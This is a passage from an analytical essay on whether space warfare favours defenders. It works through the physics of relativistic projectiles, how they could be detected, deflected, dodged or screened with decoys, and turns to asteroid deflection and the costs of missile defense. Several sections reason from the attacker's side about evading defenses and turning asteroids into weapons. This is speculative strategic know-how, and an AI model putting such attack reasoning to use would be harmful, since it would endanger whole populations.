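Millidge assumes two equal civilizations, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of distance, but his result doesn't carry over to unequal opponents. Even at a cost-exchange ratio of 0.01, an attacker who spends a hundred times what the defender owns uses up everything the defender has. Nothing in the setup guarantees that the defender comes out ahead, so the argument isn't circular, as the unsigned critique claims it is on the grounds that real opponents would usually be unequal.

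The defender must also have prepared, which by Millidge's standards means rebuilding a whole galaxy. He accepts that a first strike could wipe out a young or careless civilization much more easily than a mature and suspicious one. Humanity has not begun to prepare. A powerful civilization that kept people on Earth because they liked it there might be almost impossible to destroy and still lose the one planet it had promised to look after.

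Motive is the weakest of the assumptions. Millidge and Wiblin expect few wars because conquest would use more resources than it gained. Wiblin gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, which would end up with more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbors. Both make an exception for attackers who want destruction for its own sake. Sandberg describes one such attacker, a civilization devoted to reducing suffering, which might try to take resources away from a neighbor it believed was causing pain. Killing the people on one planet would take such an attacker very few resources compared with the wars to conquer a galaxy that Millidge has in mind.

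Millidge leaves out spying, sabotage and persuasion, although he suspects that computer security will eventually favor the defender. Sandberg worries more about these than about explosions. He sees a trade-off between information and energy. An attacker who knows exactly where you are and how you think might need only a well-judged letter. One who knows a little less can use a laser, and one who knows almost nothing has to blow up the whole area. Earth's position is public, so an attacker needs less energy. Sandberg adds that even a moving target may be vulnerable if someone with inside information can direct a missile to it.

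### A rival inside the solar system

For humans in the care of AI systems, the most likely enemy is another AI that began on Earth and has factories a few light-minutes or light-hours away. Almost none of what protects one galaxy from another would protect Earth from this rival. It would not have to cross intergalactic space or brake on arrival, and its supplies would be as close as the defender's. It would also see Earth as it was only minutes or hours ago. To dodge a beam fired from Jupiter's distance, Earth would have to move its own width off course in 87 minutes, at an average of about 2.5 kilometers per second, and no known method could do that and leave the surface livable. Aiming would also be easy, because a mirror 15 centimeters wide could keep a beam within Earth's disc at this range, whereas the galactic laser needs an aperture of around 100 million kilometers. A beam strong enough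 to do harm would still need far larger equipment to supply and handle the power.

Earth's gravity helps an attacker who uses heavier weapons. An article in the magazine Nautilus cites a paper by Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter, who point out that Earth pulls harder on incoming rocks than the smaller worlds it might fight. Anything that falls from far away reaches Earth at 11 kilometers per second or more, so it carries at least 15 times the energy of the same weight of TNT, even if the attacker adds no speed. The article still predicts peace, because colonies on Mars and the asteroids would be fragile and everyone would lose more than they gained from a war. That forecast is reasonable for human settlements, which depend on a supply of air, but machines spread through the asteroid belt would have much less to fear from retaliation.

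Preparations for an attack are also harder to recognize within a solar system. A projectile between galaxies stands out because almost nothing else there is large or fast, while a busy solar system would be full of moving rocks, mirrors and power beams, most of them harmless. Millidge notes that the equipment for an intergalactic laser hardly differs from what a civilization would build in peacetime to transmit power. The same is true of lasers used within a solar system.

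Closeness helps the defender in one way, because it puts the rival's weapons within reach. A commenter on *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argued that a giant laser in space would probably be thin, wide and easy to wreck, so a defender on Earth could break it with a projectile that cost far less. The commenter expected Earth to have the advantage until its rival grew much richer, which it could do by building a Dyson swarm to collect vastly more energy than a planet can. The essay's author largely agreed, but replied that the rival could gather its resources further out. The defender also has only one Earth and can't replace it the way a rival can replace a laser, so it may have to strike first at things that merely look like weapons.

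Rivals in the same system may not stay equal for long either. If self-replicating industry doubled every year, a four-year head start would make one side 16 times as large as the other. The essay proposes a rule for this situation: defenders should control enough resources to defeat any weapon that others could build from the rest. The cost-exchange ratio turns this into a number. If hostile parties own everything the defender does not, and could spend all of it on an attack, then

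defender's minimum share of all resources = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio).

A ratio of 1 means the defender needs half of all resources, and a ratio of 0.1 means it needs about 9 percent. A billionth would be enough only if the ratio were also about a billionth, and nothing in Millidge's argument supports a ratio anywhere near that low for a planet. The formula gives the resources the defender must have available, which is more than it would use in a peaceful century. It also assumes that everyone else would use all their resources to attack. A defender that already owned nearly all of the solar system could guard Earth with a small part of its wealth, because its enemies would have little to attack with.

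## Could a projectile near the speed of light be seen and turned aside?

Defense against a projectile moving at nearly the speed of light isn't hopeless, because pushing it off course takes far less energy than launching it. Whether anyone could do so in time depends on how early they see it and on whether it dodges. The light that would reveal the projectile travels hardly faster than the projectile itself, so defenders never know quite where it is. *'The Killing Star' by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski* (2024), an online review of a 1995 novel, gives this as the reason nothing can stop such a projectile, which is the usual explanation in science fiction. The example throughout is one tonne of tungsten moving at 90 percent of light speed (0.9c).

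### What one tonne can do

An object of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.9c, γ is 2.29, so a one-tonne projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 28 gigatons of TNT. That is more than 500 times the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. A tungsten ball of that mass would be 46 centimeters wide. Matching the Chicxulub impact would take about 2,600 tonnes, or a tungsten ball 6.4 meters wide.

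The atmosphere offers little protection. The air above a patch of ground as wide as the one-tonne ball weighs 1.7 tonnes, which is enough to stop the ball, but the ball would then release its energy in the air. Siraj and Loeb (2020), in *Observational Signatures of Sub-Relativistic Meteors*, simulated pebbles of up to 10 centimeters in radius hitting the atmosphere at a tenth of light speed. At least 96 percent of the energy released went into a violently expanding column of hot gas, and most of the rest became light. To reach the ground, an attacker could shape the tonne into a rod 10 centimeters thick and 6.6 meters long, which would meet only about 80 kilograms of air.

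A projectile needs a long distance to reach such a speed. Under a steady acceleration a, that distance is (γ − 1)c²/a. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) applies this formula to starships. At the acceleration of Earth's gravity (1 g), reaching 0.9c takes 1.2 light-years. At 1,000 g it still takes about 80 astronomical units (AU), or 80 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A rival with factories among the planets would need either a launcher that worked at many thousands of g or a starting point far outside the planets' orbits.

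### How much warning there is

Suppose defenders on Earth first see the projectile at a distance x. The light that shows it to them took a time x/c to arrive, and the projectile takes x/v, so

warning time = x/v − x/c = (x/c)(c/v − 1).

For a projectile moving at 0.9c, the warning time is a ninth of the time light takes to cover the distance. A launch seen from one light-year away gives about 41 days of warning. If the projectile is first seen at 40 AU, roughly as far away as Pluto, the warning is 37 minutes, or less than four minutes at 0.99c.

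Defenders at the target have about 400 seconds to deal with a projectile one light-hour away. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* allows them about 4,000, but that is the projectile's entire flight time, and the light that reveals it takes 3,600 seconds to reach them.

An attacker with a fixed amount of energy gains by launching less mass at a higher speed. According to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a kilogram carries 28 megatons at 0.9c and 131 megatons at 0.99c. At the higher speed, the attacker could therefore launch about a fifth of the mass, do similar damage, and cut the warning time by a factor of eleven.

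### Seeing it coming

The launch may be the easiest part to see. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) cites an estimate by the engineer Robert Zubrin that visible light from a starship's engine could be detectable from hundreds of light-years away, and its low-frequency radio emission from thousands. A ship approaching the observer at close to light speed would look brighter still, because its motion concentrates the light forward (*Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey*, 2022). *The Search for Technosignatures* adds that exhaust trails are relatively easy to detect because they stretch across so much space.

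A one-tonne projectile would be much harder to detect. It needs no engine, because the attacker can push it with a laser, and it never brakes. If the launch took a day, the power going into the projectile would average about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts. Even if an equal amount of power escaped as light in all directions, the launch would be only about a three-hundred-billionth as bright as the Sun. A launcher close to a star could hide that light in the star's glare. Launching from further away would make the light fainter still, but would give defenders more time if they noticed it.

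The projectile runs into gas, which heats it and makes it glow. In *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, Hoang and Loeb (2020) calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope could see the glow of an object moving at about a tenth of light speed if it were half a meter wide at 1 AU, or more than 100 meters wide at 10 AU. The tungsten ball is about half a meter wide, and at 0.9c a sighting at 1 AU gives 55 seconds of warning.

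Their formulas don't extend to 0.9c, but the same physics gives a rough answer. At 40 AU there is about one hydrogen atom in every ten cubic centimeters. At 0.9c, that gas would deliver about 17 kilowatts per square meter to the front of the ball, about 12 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. If the ball absorbed all of it, its temperature would settle at around 250°C. To an observer straight ahead, the ball's motion would make it look like an object at 2,000°C and about 360 times as bright as it would be at rest. It would still be only a tenth as bright as the faintest object that Hoang and Loeb think Webb could detect in an exposure of nearly three hours. The defenders have 37 minutes, and Webb's main camera covers about one fifteen-millionth of the sky at a time.

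Hoang and Loeb warn that fast objects are hard to detect because they streak across the field of view and most surveys discard them. A projectile on a collision course, however, barely moves against the stars. It would look like a faint new star that brightened quickly, and telescopes could at least keep it in view.

The attacker can't prevent the heating, but can reduce it and send the heat elsewhere. The rod collects only about a twentieth as much gas as the ball. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, suggested a needle shape for real interstellar probes to reduce damage. A cooling system could also radiate the heat backward, but what *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) calls the headlight effect makes this harder. If an object at 0.9c radiates evenly in all directions in its own frame of reference, half of its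 radiation ends up in a forward cone extending 26 degrees to either side of its path. An attacker might keep the center of that cone dark so that Earth saw nothing, but sensors away from Earth could still detect the light near its edge.

Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, propose detecting a fast object by its reflection of the faint microwaves left over from the Big Bang, a signal that does not depend on engines or heat. The object reflects these microwaves, which fill space, at higher frequencies. As it passes, an observer off to one side would see the reflection brighten rapidly while its apparent temperature dropped. They know of no natural source that behaves this way. The signal is clear at 0.95c and above but much weaker at 0.64c, and they had not yet calculated its detection range. The range must be very short for a small projectile,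 because at 0.9c the microwaves deliver less than a ten-thousandth of a watt per square meter to the front of the ball, about 200 million times less than the gas does. *The Search for Technosignatures* notes that the reflection would be hard to tell apart from natural distortions of the same background.

### Pushing it aside

By the time light from 40 AU reaches Earth, the projectile is only 4 AU away. A laser beam fired at that moment meets it 17.5 minutes later at a distance of 2.1 AU, which leaves 19.5 minutes before impact. In general,

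time left to drift = (x/v) × (c − v) ÷ (c + v).

To shift by Earth's radius in those 19.5 minutes, the projectile needs a sideways speed of 5.5 kilometers per second. The table gives the same calculation for other distances.

| First seen at | Warning at 0.9c | Time left when a beam from Earth arrives | Sideways speed needed | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 55 seconds | 29 seconds | 220 km/s | 5 seconds |
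| 40 AU | 37 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 5.5 km/s | 3.4 minutes |
| 1,000 AU | 15 hours | 8 hours | 220 m/s | 84 minutes |
| 1 light-year | 41 days | 21 days | 3.5 m/s | 3.7 days |

If the vapor that the laser boils off leaves at 100 kilometers per second, the projectile must lose about an eighth of its mass and absorb roughly 6 × 10¹¹ joules. The projectile's approach multiplies the energy of light that meets it head-on by 4.4 at this speed, so the beam needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ joules. That is close to the minimum that would work and about a billionth of the projectile's own energy.

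Most of the light would miss, however. At 2.1 AU, an infrared laser with a 10-kilometer-wide mirror makes a spot 77 meters across, so only one part in 28,000 of the beam would hit the ball. This raises the energy needed to about 4 × 10¹⁵ joules. Delivering that energy in 100 seconds would take twice the power humanity uses today, but the energy is still only one part in 30,000 of what the attacker put into the projectile.

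A beam from Earth pushes the projectile backward along its own path, not sideways, so it arrives slightly later and still hits. Slowing it enough could in principle make it miss, because Earth moves its own radius along its orbit in three and a half minutes. But to delay the projectile by that long, the defenders would have to remove more than half its energy.

Vapor leaves a surface at right angles, so a beam from straight ahead can push the projectile sideways if its nose slopes and the beam heats one side of the nose more than the other. The attacker can prevent this by giving the projectile a symmetrical nose and spinning it, so that the sideways pushes cancel out. Firing from the side, using stations far from Earth, is more reliable. Engineers planning to move asteroids with lasers have a similar choice, and *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) describes both an orbiting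 array that works from a distance and a smaller craft that flies out to the asteroid.

A station near the projectile's path could also act much earlier. If one happened to be in the right place at 40 AU, it could push the projectile six hours before impact, and a sideways speed of 290 meters per second would be enough to make it miss Earth. A beam sent from Earth after a sighting at the same distance would have to give the projectile 19 times that sideways speed.

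### A projectile that dodges

The calculation so far assumes that the defenders know exactly where to aim, but from Earth they would not. They would aim using light that left the projectile at 40 AU, and that information would be almost six hours old when their beam reached the projectile at 2.1 AU. If a small thruster changed the projectile's sideways speed by 50 meters per second just after that light left, the projectile could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 1,050 kilometers when the beam arrived. To be sure of deflecting it, the defenders would have to cover the whole circle with their 77-meter spot. That would take about 24,000 times the projectile's energy, compared with one part in 30,000 if they knew exactly where to aim.

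Dodging is easy for the attacker because Earth is so large. A projectile aimed at the center of the planet can shift a thousand kilometers or so in a random direction and still hit. Its thruster needs a timer and a source of random numbers but no sensors, so blinding the projectile wouldn't stop it from dodging.

The faster a projectile travels, the less sustained thrust can move it sideways. Reiss and Feng give the sideways shift as at²/2γ², where a is the acceleration felt on board and t is the time measured by outside observers. An hour of thrust at 1 g shifts a projectile traveling at 0.9c by about 12,000 kilometers, nearly the width of Earth, but shifts one at 0.99c by only 1,300. For a ship with a γ of 10,000, even a year of thrust at 1 g produces a shift of less than 50,000 kilometers. Reiss and Feng conclude that very fast ships would be easy to destroy once an enemy knew their course,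 and that an unpredictable path would reduce the danger. An attacker therefore has to trade speed, which leaves the defender less time, against the ability to dodge.

The flight can also damage delicate equipment. A projectile launched from a light-year away will miss Earth if its sideways speed is wrong by even 18 centimeters per second, so it almost certainly has to check its position and correct its course along the way. Semyonov, in *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight*, calculates that at 0.9c the gas in space becomes radiation that only several meters of titanium would stop, and a forward-looking camera can't see through that shielding. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) warns that this flow of gas and dust makes any maneuver at such speeds dangerous. An attacker near the limits of technology has probably solved these problems as well as physics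 allows.

A defender can counter dodging by shooting from close by, but this requires a station already in place near the projectile's path. A station one light-second (300,000 kilometers) from the path sees the projectile one second late, and its beam takes another second to arrive. In those two seconds, the same thruster can move the projectile by only 100 meters. A 10-meter mirror can keep the beam about 70 meters wide at that range.

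### Putting dust in the way

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* argues that stopping such a projectile would be extraordinarily hard, since an interceptor must either match its speed or put a barrier precisely in its path. But the barrier can be very light, because the projectile's motion supplies the energy of the collision. At 0.9c, hitting one gram of any material releases as much energy as 28 kilotons of TNT. Hitting about 50 micrograms would release enough to vaporize the one-tonne tungsten projectile.

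Natural dust is too thin to protect a planet from such a projectile. Hoang and colleagues found that it would wear about half a millimeter off the front of a probe moving at 0.2c over a path equivalent to about one light-year near the Sun. Nobody knows exactly what a denser screen would do at higher speeds. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), no theory yet describes how a dust grain behaves when it hits a solid at close to light speed.

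Vaporizing the projectile does not stop it either. The vapor keeps the same speed and course and will reach Earth unless it has time to spread out. *PI Terminal Defense* (2023) proposes breaking up asteroids so that the fragments miss Earth if the interception is early. If it is late, the atmosphere is meant to absorb the fragments' energy. Relying on the atmosphere would work badly against a projectile near the speed of light. If the remains of the one-tonne projectile covered the whole face of Earth, they would bring about 900 kilojoules to every square meter in the form of fast atomic nuclei. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* cites a study in which Thomas and colleagues estimated that a gamma-ray burst delivering 100 kilojoules per square meter would destroy about a third of the ozone layer, with damage lasting more than five years. Nuclei might do more or less harm than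 gamma rays, but defenders could not count on the atmosphere to make the remains safe.

The dust must therefore be far from Earth. At 2.1 AU, the rod-shaped projectile must hit about 0.7 milligrams of dust for the blast to throw most of the debris clear of the planet, assuming all the energy goes into pushing the pieces sideways. A shell of dust that protected Earth in this way from every direction would weigh about 10²⁰ kilograms, a ninth the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The total would be the same at other distances. A shell twice as far away has four times the area, but each square meter needs only a quarter of the dust because the debris has twice as long to spread.

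Such a shell of dust could not stay in place, because every grain would follow its own orbit around the Sun. It would also glow in sunlight and make faint objects behind it harder to see. Scattering dust only where a projectile is about to pass would take far less material, but as with lasers, someone would have to be nearby and know that the projectile was coming.

### Decoys and swarms

An attacker will probably send more than one projectile. Suppose each shot by a defender fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent of each other. To keep the chance that anything gets through below one percent, the number of shots at each projectile must be about

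log₁₀(100 × number of projectiles).

The defense needs two shots against one projectile, five per projectile against a thousand, and eight per projectile against a million. The total number of shots therefore grows slightly faster than the size of the attack, from two to 5,000 to eight million.

Defenders would have to fire all their shots without knowing which are needed, because there is no time to save shots by waiting to see which ones failed. In the 40 AU example, people on Earth would see the result of their first shot less than two minutes before impact, and a second beam would then have to give the projectile a sideways speed of more than 100 kilometers per second. Extra shots also don't help against a failure that affects every station, such as a software fault or a projectile that no sensor detects.

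A decoy has to fly as fast as the real projectile, so even a light one takes a lot of energy to launch. A hollow one-kilogram shell that looks like the tungsten ball takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, and it would hit Earth with the energy of 28 megatons of TNT if the defenders ignored it. Adding a thousand of these shells to each real projectile doubles the attacker's launch energy and gives the defenders a thousand times as many targets. The gas in space would slow the light shells more than the heavy balls, but Semyonov finds the drag near the Sun so small that this would hardly help the defenders tell them apart.

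The defender still needs less energy than the attacker. For a station 10 AU from Earth, each shot takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 1/80,000 of the energy the attacker puts into a real projectile. Against 2,600 one-tonne projectiles, each with a thousand decoys, the defender would need nine shots per target, using about a twentieth of the attacker's energy in total.

The damage from a projectile that gets through depends on how the attacker divides the mass. A one-tonne projectile would devastate a region without ending humanity. If the attacker put all 2,600 tonnes into one body and hid it among light decoys, a single miss by the defender would allow an impact on the scale of Chicxulub.

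A large attack would still be dangerous if its mass were divided more finely. Spread evenly over Earth's surface, the energy of 2,600 tonnes at 0.9c equals about 20 days of full sunlight, and it could all arrive within seconds. Gas along the way would not stop small pieces, since Siraj and Loeb calculate that a one-millimeter grain could travel more than 160,000 light-years before hitting its own mass in gas. Dust would wear such a grain away much sooner, so an attacker would do better to send large bodies and break them up near the end of the trip.

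### What Earth would need

Earth would need lasers close to any path a projectile might take and sensors much further out. If the lasers formed a sphere at 10 AU, about as far out as Saturn, a projectile at 0.9c would reach Earth 92 minutes after passing them, and they would have to give it a sideways speed of about 1.2 kilometers per second to make it miss. Putting a laser within one light-second of every possible path would take about 100 million sites. A smaller sphere would need fewer sites, but each laser would have to push harder.

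Sensors could be placed 1,000 AU out. About four million would cover a sphere of that radius if each could detect a half-meter object 1 AU away, the range Hoang and Loeb give for Webb. But they would have to do in minutes or less what takes Webb hours. A sensor's warning would reach the inner solar system before the projectile did, and a power station near the Sun would then have about 12 hours to send energy to the right lasers. Firing six shots at each of 2,600 projectiles would take around 25 times humanity's present power use over those 12 hours, or about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

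The defender's main burden is equipment. The attacker can send every projectile through the same small part of the sphere, where each laser has about two seconds to fire. Twelve hours is enough to redirect power but not to move lasers across the solar system, so each of the 100 million sites needs enough lasers to face the whole attack. At one shot per laser, stopping 2,600 projectiles requires more than 15,000 lasers at every site, or about 1.5 trillion in all, which is about 600 million per projectile. At 10,000 tonnes each, the lasers would together weigh about a sixtieth as much as Ceres. A civilization that owned the solar system could build them, but a rival able to launch thousands of projectiles could add more with far less equipment than the defender would need to keep up.

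Faster projectiles require a larger sensor network. At 0.99c, an alarm from 1,000 AU would be too late, because the power would reach the lasers more than an hour after the projectile had passed them. To restore about the same margin, the defender would have to put the sensors at 10,000 AU, a sixth of a light-year from the Sun, and would need 400 million of them instead of four million. Even those sensors would miss a projectile launched from inside their sphere, so the defender would also have to find any launcher a rival built there.

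## What do asteroid deflection and missile defense show so far?

Nobody has had to stop a projectile moving near the speed of light, but people have changed one asteroid's path and have spent more than 65 years trying to shoot down ballistic missiles. Moving an asteroid takes very little effort if astronomers find it years ahead. Stopping a missile so far appears to cost far more than building one.

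### A push of a few millimeters per second

On September 26, 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 meters wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. DART weighed about 550 kilograms and cost $314 million, according to Live Science's *'Swarm of boulders' in space shows the gory aftermath*. It hit at about 6 kilometers per second. NASA aimed to change the time Dimorphos takes to circle Didymos, then 11 hours and 55 minutes, by at least 73 seconds. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, report that the impact shortened it by 33 minutes, give or take one. They had expected the spacecraft's momentum alone to shorten it by about 7 minutes.

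The rest came from rock that the crash threw backward, which pushed Dimorphos the way exhaust pushes a rocket. Researchers express the gain as a momentum enhancement factor:

β = momentum the asteroid gained ÷ momentum the spacecraft brought.

If β is above 2, the debris contributed more momentum than the spacecraft did. *Ejecta Evolution Following a Planned Impact into an Asteroid* (2023) gives a value of 3.6, assuming the two asteroids have the same density. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) allows for a range of densities and gives values from 2.2 to 4.9.

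The European Space Agency's (ESA) Hera spacecraft is now at Didymos to narrow that range, and its team presented the first findings on November 25, 2026. The crash flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater the size of a sports stadium, as wide as the asteroid itself, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). The rest of Dimorphos's surface looks much as it did before the impact, but the asteroid now tumbles as it orbits, and hundreds of boulders a few meters across circle the pair. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* explains that Hera's team still has to measure the asteroid's mass, which researchers need to calculate β and predict how other asteroids would respond. The observations will take about six months.

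The change in the orbit corresponds to a change in speed of about 2.7 millimeters per second, or ten meters an hour. Such a small push can save a planet because its effect keeps growing. An asteroid that speeds up or slows down slightly also takes a slightly different time to go around the Sun, so it gets further ahead or behind on every lap. After several laps,

shift along the path ≈ 3 × change in speed × time.

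If an asteroid like Dimorphos were ten years away from hitting the center of Earth, DART's push would shift it by about 2,600 kilometers. It would have to shift by about 8,000 kilometers to miss, which is Earth's radius plus an allowance for gravity bending its path inward. That takes a velocity change of 8.5 millimeters per second, so four spacecraft like DART should be enough. Together they would carry about a twenty-millionth of the energy the asteroid would release if it struck at 20 kilometers per second. With only a month's warning, the same asteroid would need a change of 3 meters per second, more than a thousand times what DART achieved.

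An asteroid's size matters as much as the warning time. An asteroid one kilometer wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, so deflecting it with ten years' warning would take more than 900 spacecraft like DART. Defenders would want a nuclear explosive instead, or several more decades of warning.

### Finding asteroids early enough

About 25,000 asteroids more than 140 meters wide come near Earth, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. An asteroid that size could devastate a region. NASA plans to launch a space telescope called NEO Surveyor in September 2027 to look for the rest. It will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find dark ones and search closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* shows engineers inspecting the telescope's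 sunshade in July 2026.

The telescope should find two thirds of these asteroids within five years and 90 percent within 10 to 12 years, at a cost of $1.2 billion, according to TGRT Haber's Turkish news report *NASA'dan Dünya için hayati karar*. Adding four spacecraft at DART's price brings the total to about $2.5 billion, or roughly two thousandths of a percent of one year's world economic output. That is a low price for protection, but natural asteroids don't conceal themselves, maneuver to avoid interception or arrive in greater numbers in response to a defense.

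After finding an asteroid, astronomers may also need more observations to learn whether it will hit Earth. When they discovered 2024 YR4, which is 40 to 90 meters wide, they could not rule out an impact in December 2032. TGRT Haber reports that further observations raised the probability to 3.1 percent by February 18, 2025, and that it had fallen to 0.36 percent three days later. It soon fell to almost nothing. Acting on such early warnings would mostly mean deflecting asteroids that were going to miss, but waiting for certainty leaves less time for a small push to move an asteroid off course.

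### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who can turn an asteroid away from Earth can also turn one toward it. They argued that building a deflection system before anyone needed it might be more dangerous than the asteroids. Asteroids big enough to threaten civilization hit Earth only once in several hundred thousand years, and reckless governments come to power far more often than that. Sagan favored searching for asteroids first and developing a way to move them only if the search found a real threat.

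For every asteroid that hits Earth, a few thousand others pass closer than the Moon, because a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit has about 3,600 times the area of Earth's disc. If an asteroid of 140 meters or more hits once in 20,000 years, one passes inside the Moon's orbit every five to ten years. Someone able to shift an asteroid's path by up to the distance to the Moon could turn any of these near misses into a weapon.

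The idea of using asteroids as weapons is older than the dilemma, since the engineer Dandridge Cole raised it in the early 1960s. The usual objection is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It takes years to arrive, while a missile crosses the world in under an hour. Anyone with a telescope can watch it coming, and the victim can deflect it again or retaliate. It is also very hard to aim. Shifting an asteroid by the distance to the Moon over ten years requires changing its speed by about 41 centimeters per second. An error of 20 percent in that change would put the asteroid about 78,000 kilometers off target, or twelve times Earth's radius. A defender can allow for the same error by pushing 20 percent harder, because the asteroid only has to miss Earth.

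These are good reasons for a government not to attack its neighbor with an asteroid. They apply less to an attacker that wants to kill everyone and has no deadline. Such an attacker doesn't need to hit a particular country, and it could correct the asteroid's course by leaving an engine on it. It could also start with one of the thousands of asteroids that nobody has found.

If both sides use the same kind of engine, the cost-exchange ratio depends on how early the defender notices the attack. Suppose the attacker changes an asteroid's speed by 41 centimeters per second ten years before impact. With a year left, the defender needs a change of only 8 to 25 centimeters per second, depending on the orbit, because the asteroid just has to miss Earth, not return to a path as far away as the Moon. That puts the ratio well below 1. With a month left, the defender needs 3 meters per second, and the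 ratio is about 7. The attacker can also keep pushing the asteroid back toward Earth. The defender has the advantage as long as it has good telescopes and engines of its own.

### Breaking an asteroid up late

In *PI Terminal Defense*, the physicist Philip Lubin proposes breaking up asteroids that are found too late to push aside. The method, PI (short for "pulverize it"), would put an array of fast, heavy rods in the asteroid's path to break it into pieces no more than about 10 meters wide. Any pieces that still hit the atmosphere would do so at different places and times, so their shock waves would reach the ground separately instead of as one huge blast.

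Lubin calculates that if the pieces of a shattered asteroid fly apart at one meter per second, defenders could break up a 50-meter asteroid as late as five hours before impact, a 100-meter one a day before, and a 370-meter one ten days before. He allows 60 days for an asteroid one kilometer wide. Pushing any of these asteroids aside so late would be far harder.

Nobody has tried this on an asteroid, and DART gives only indirect evidence. Dimorphos is probably a pile of rubble held together by weak gravity, according to ESA's *Hubble sees boulders escaping from asteroid Dimorphos* (2023). DART's impact dug a crater as wide as the asteroid but left most of it in one piece, even though rubble should be easy to scatter. An attacker could also choose an asteroid made of solid metal.

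Breaking up an incoming asteroid just before it arrives could save a region or a country if the asteroid is modest in size, but it couldn't protect humanity from the largest ones, because the atmosphere can absorb only so much heat. The fragments of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would bring in enough energy to warm all the air on Earth by nearly 60°C. Breaking it up early would be difficult too, because an asteroid ten kilometers wide has enough gravity to pull itself back together unless the pieces separate at more than about six meters per second.

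### Nitze's test

Missile defense has to deal with an opponent who responds. In 1985, when President Reagan wanted a shield against Soviet missiles, his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze set conditions for any such system. It had to survive a direct attack, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defense had to cost less than the extra offense it would stop. Otherwise the Soviet Union could overcome the shield by building more missiles, and both sides would have spent more money without becoming safer.

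The test requires the cost-exchange ratio for the *next* missile to be below 1, so a defense can fail even if its average ratio is below 1. If a country has already paid for radars and ten interceptors, stopping the first few missiles may cost little more, but stopping the eleventh might require a whole new base.

The current American program is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the country from every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The official price through 2035 has risen from $175 billion to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for 60 percent of that.

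The two figures probably describe different systems. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says outside analysts misunderstand its design, but the Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public details. A first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing weapons to defend against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a small hostile state. More advanced technology is due by 2035. Guetlein has not committed to putting interceptors in orbit. "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," he told lawmakers, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

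The CBO's design includes 7,800 interceptor satellites at $22 million each, which together could engage only ten intercontinental missiles launched at once. Air drag at their low altitude would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to build about 30,000 over two decades, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. This layer alone would cost $743 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it could engage. The CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

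### Why one missile takes hundreds of interceptors

The best time to stop a missile is while its engines are burning, when it is bright, slow and still in one piece. But this boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by when the missile takes off. Satellites in low orbit circle the planet, so at any given moment nearly all of them are far from the launch site.

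The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to defend against North Korean missiles. The number depends on the missiles' fuel, because solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner, and on whether the system fires automatically or gives people 30 seconds to decide.

| Attack | Automatic firing | 30 seconds to decide |
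|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile (burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile (burns for about 170 seconds) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors rises so steeply because each one guards a circle. An interceptor with time to fly only half as far covers a quarter of the area, so the defender needs four times as many. That is roughly the difference between the liquid-fuel and solid-fuel missiles. The estimates also favor the defense, since they assume every interceptor works and leave out Alaska and the northernmost cities of the other states.

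The physicists estimate that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy. North Korea could add another missile for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to keep up. The physicists note that the offense has a large advantage even if this estimate is off by a factor of ten. The CBO's constellation has 780 satellites for each missile, so it would pass Nitze's test only if each satellite cost no more than about $26,000, even before any replacements. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) similarly calls orbiting interceptors an expensive yet brittle defense that Russia and China could easily get around.

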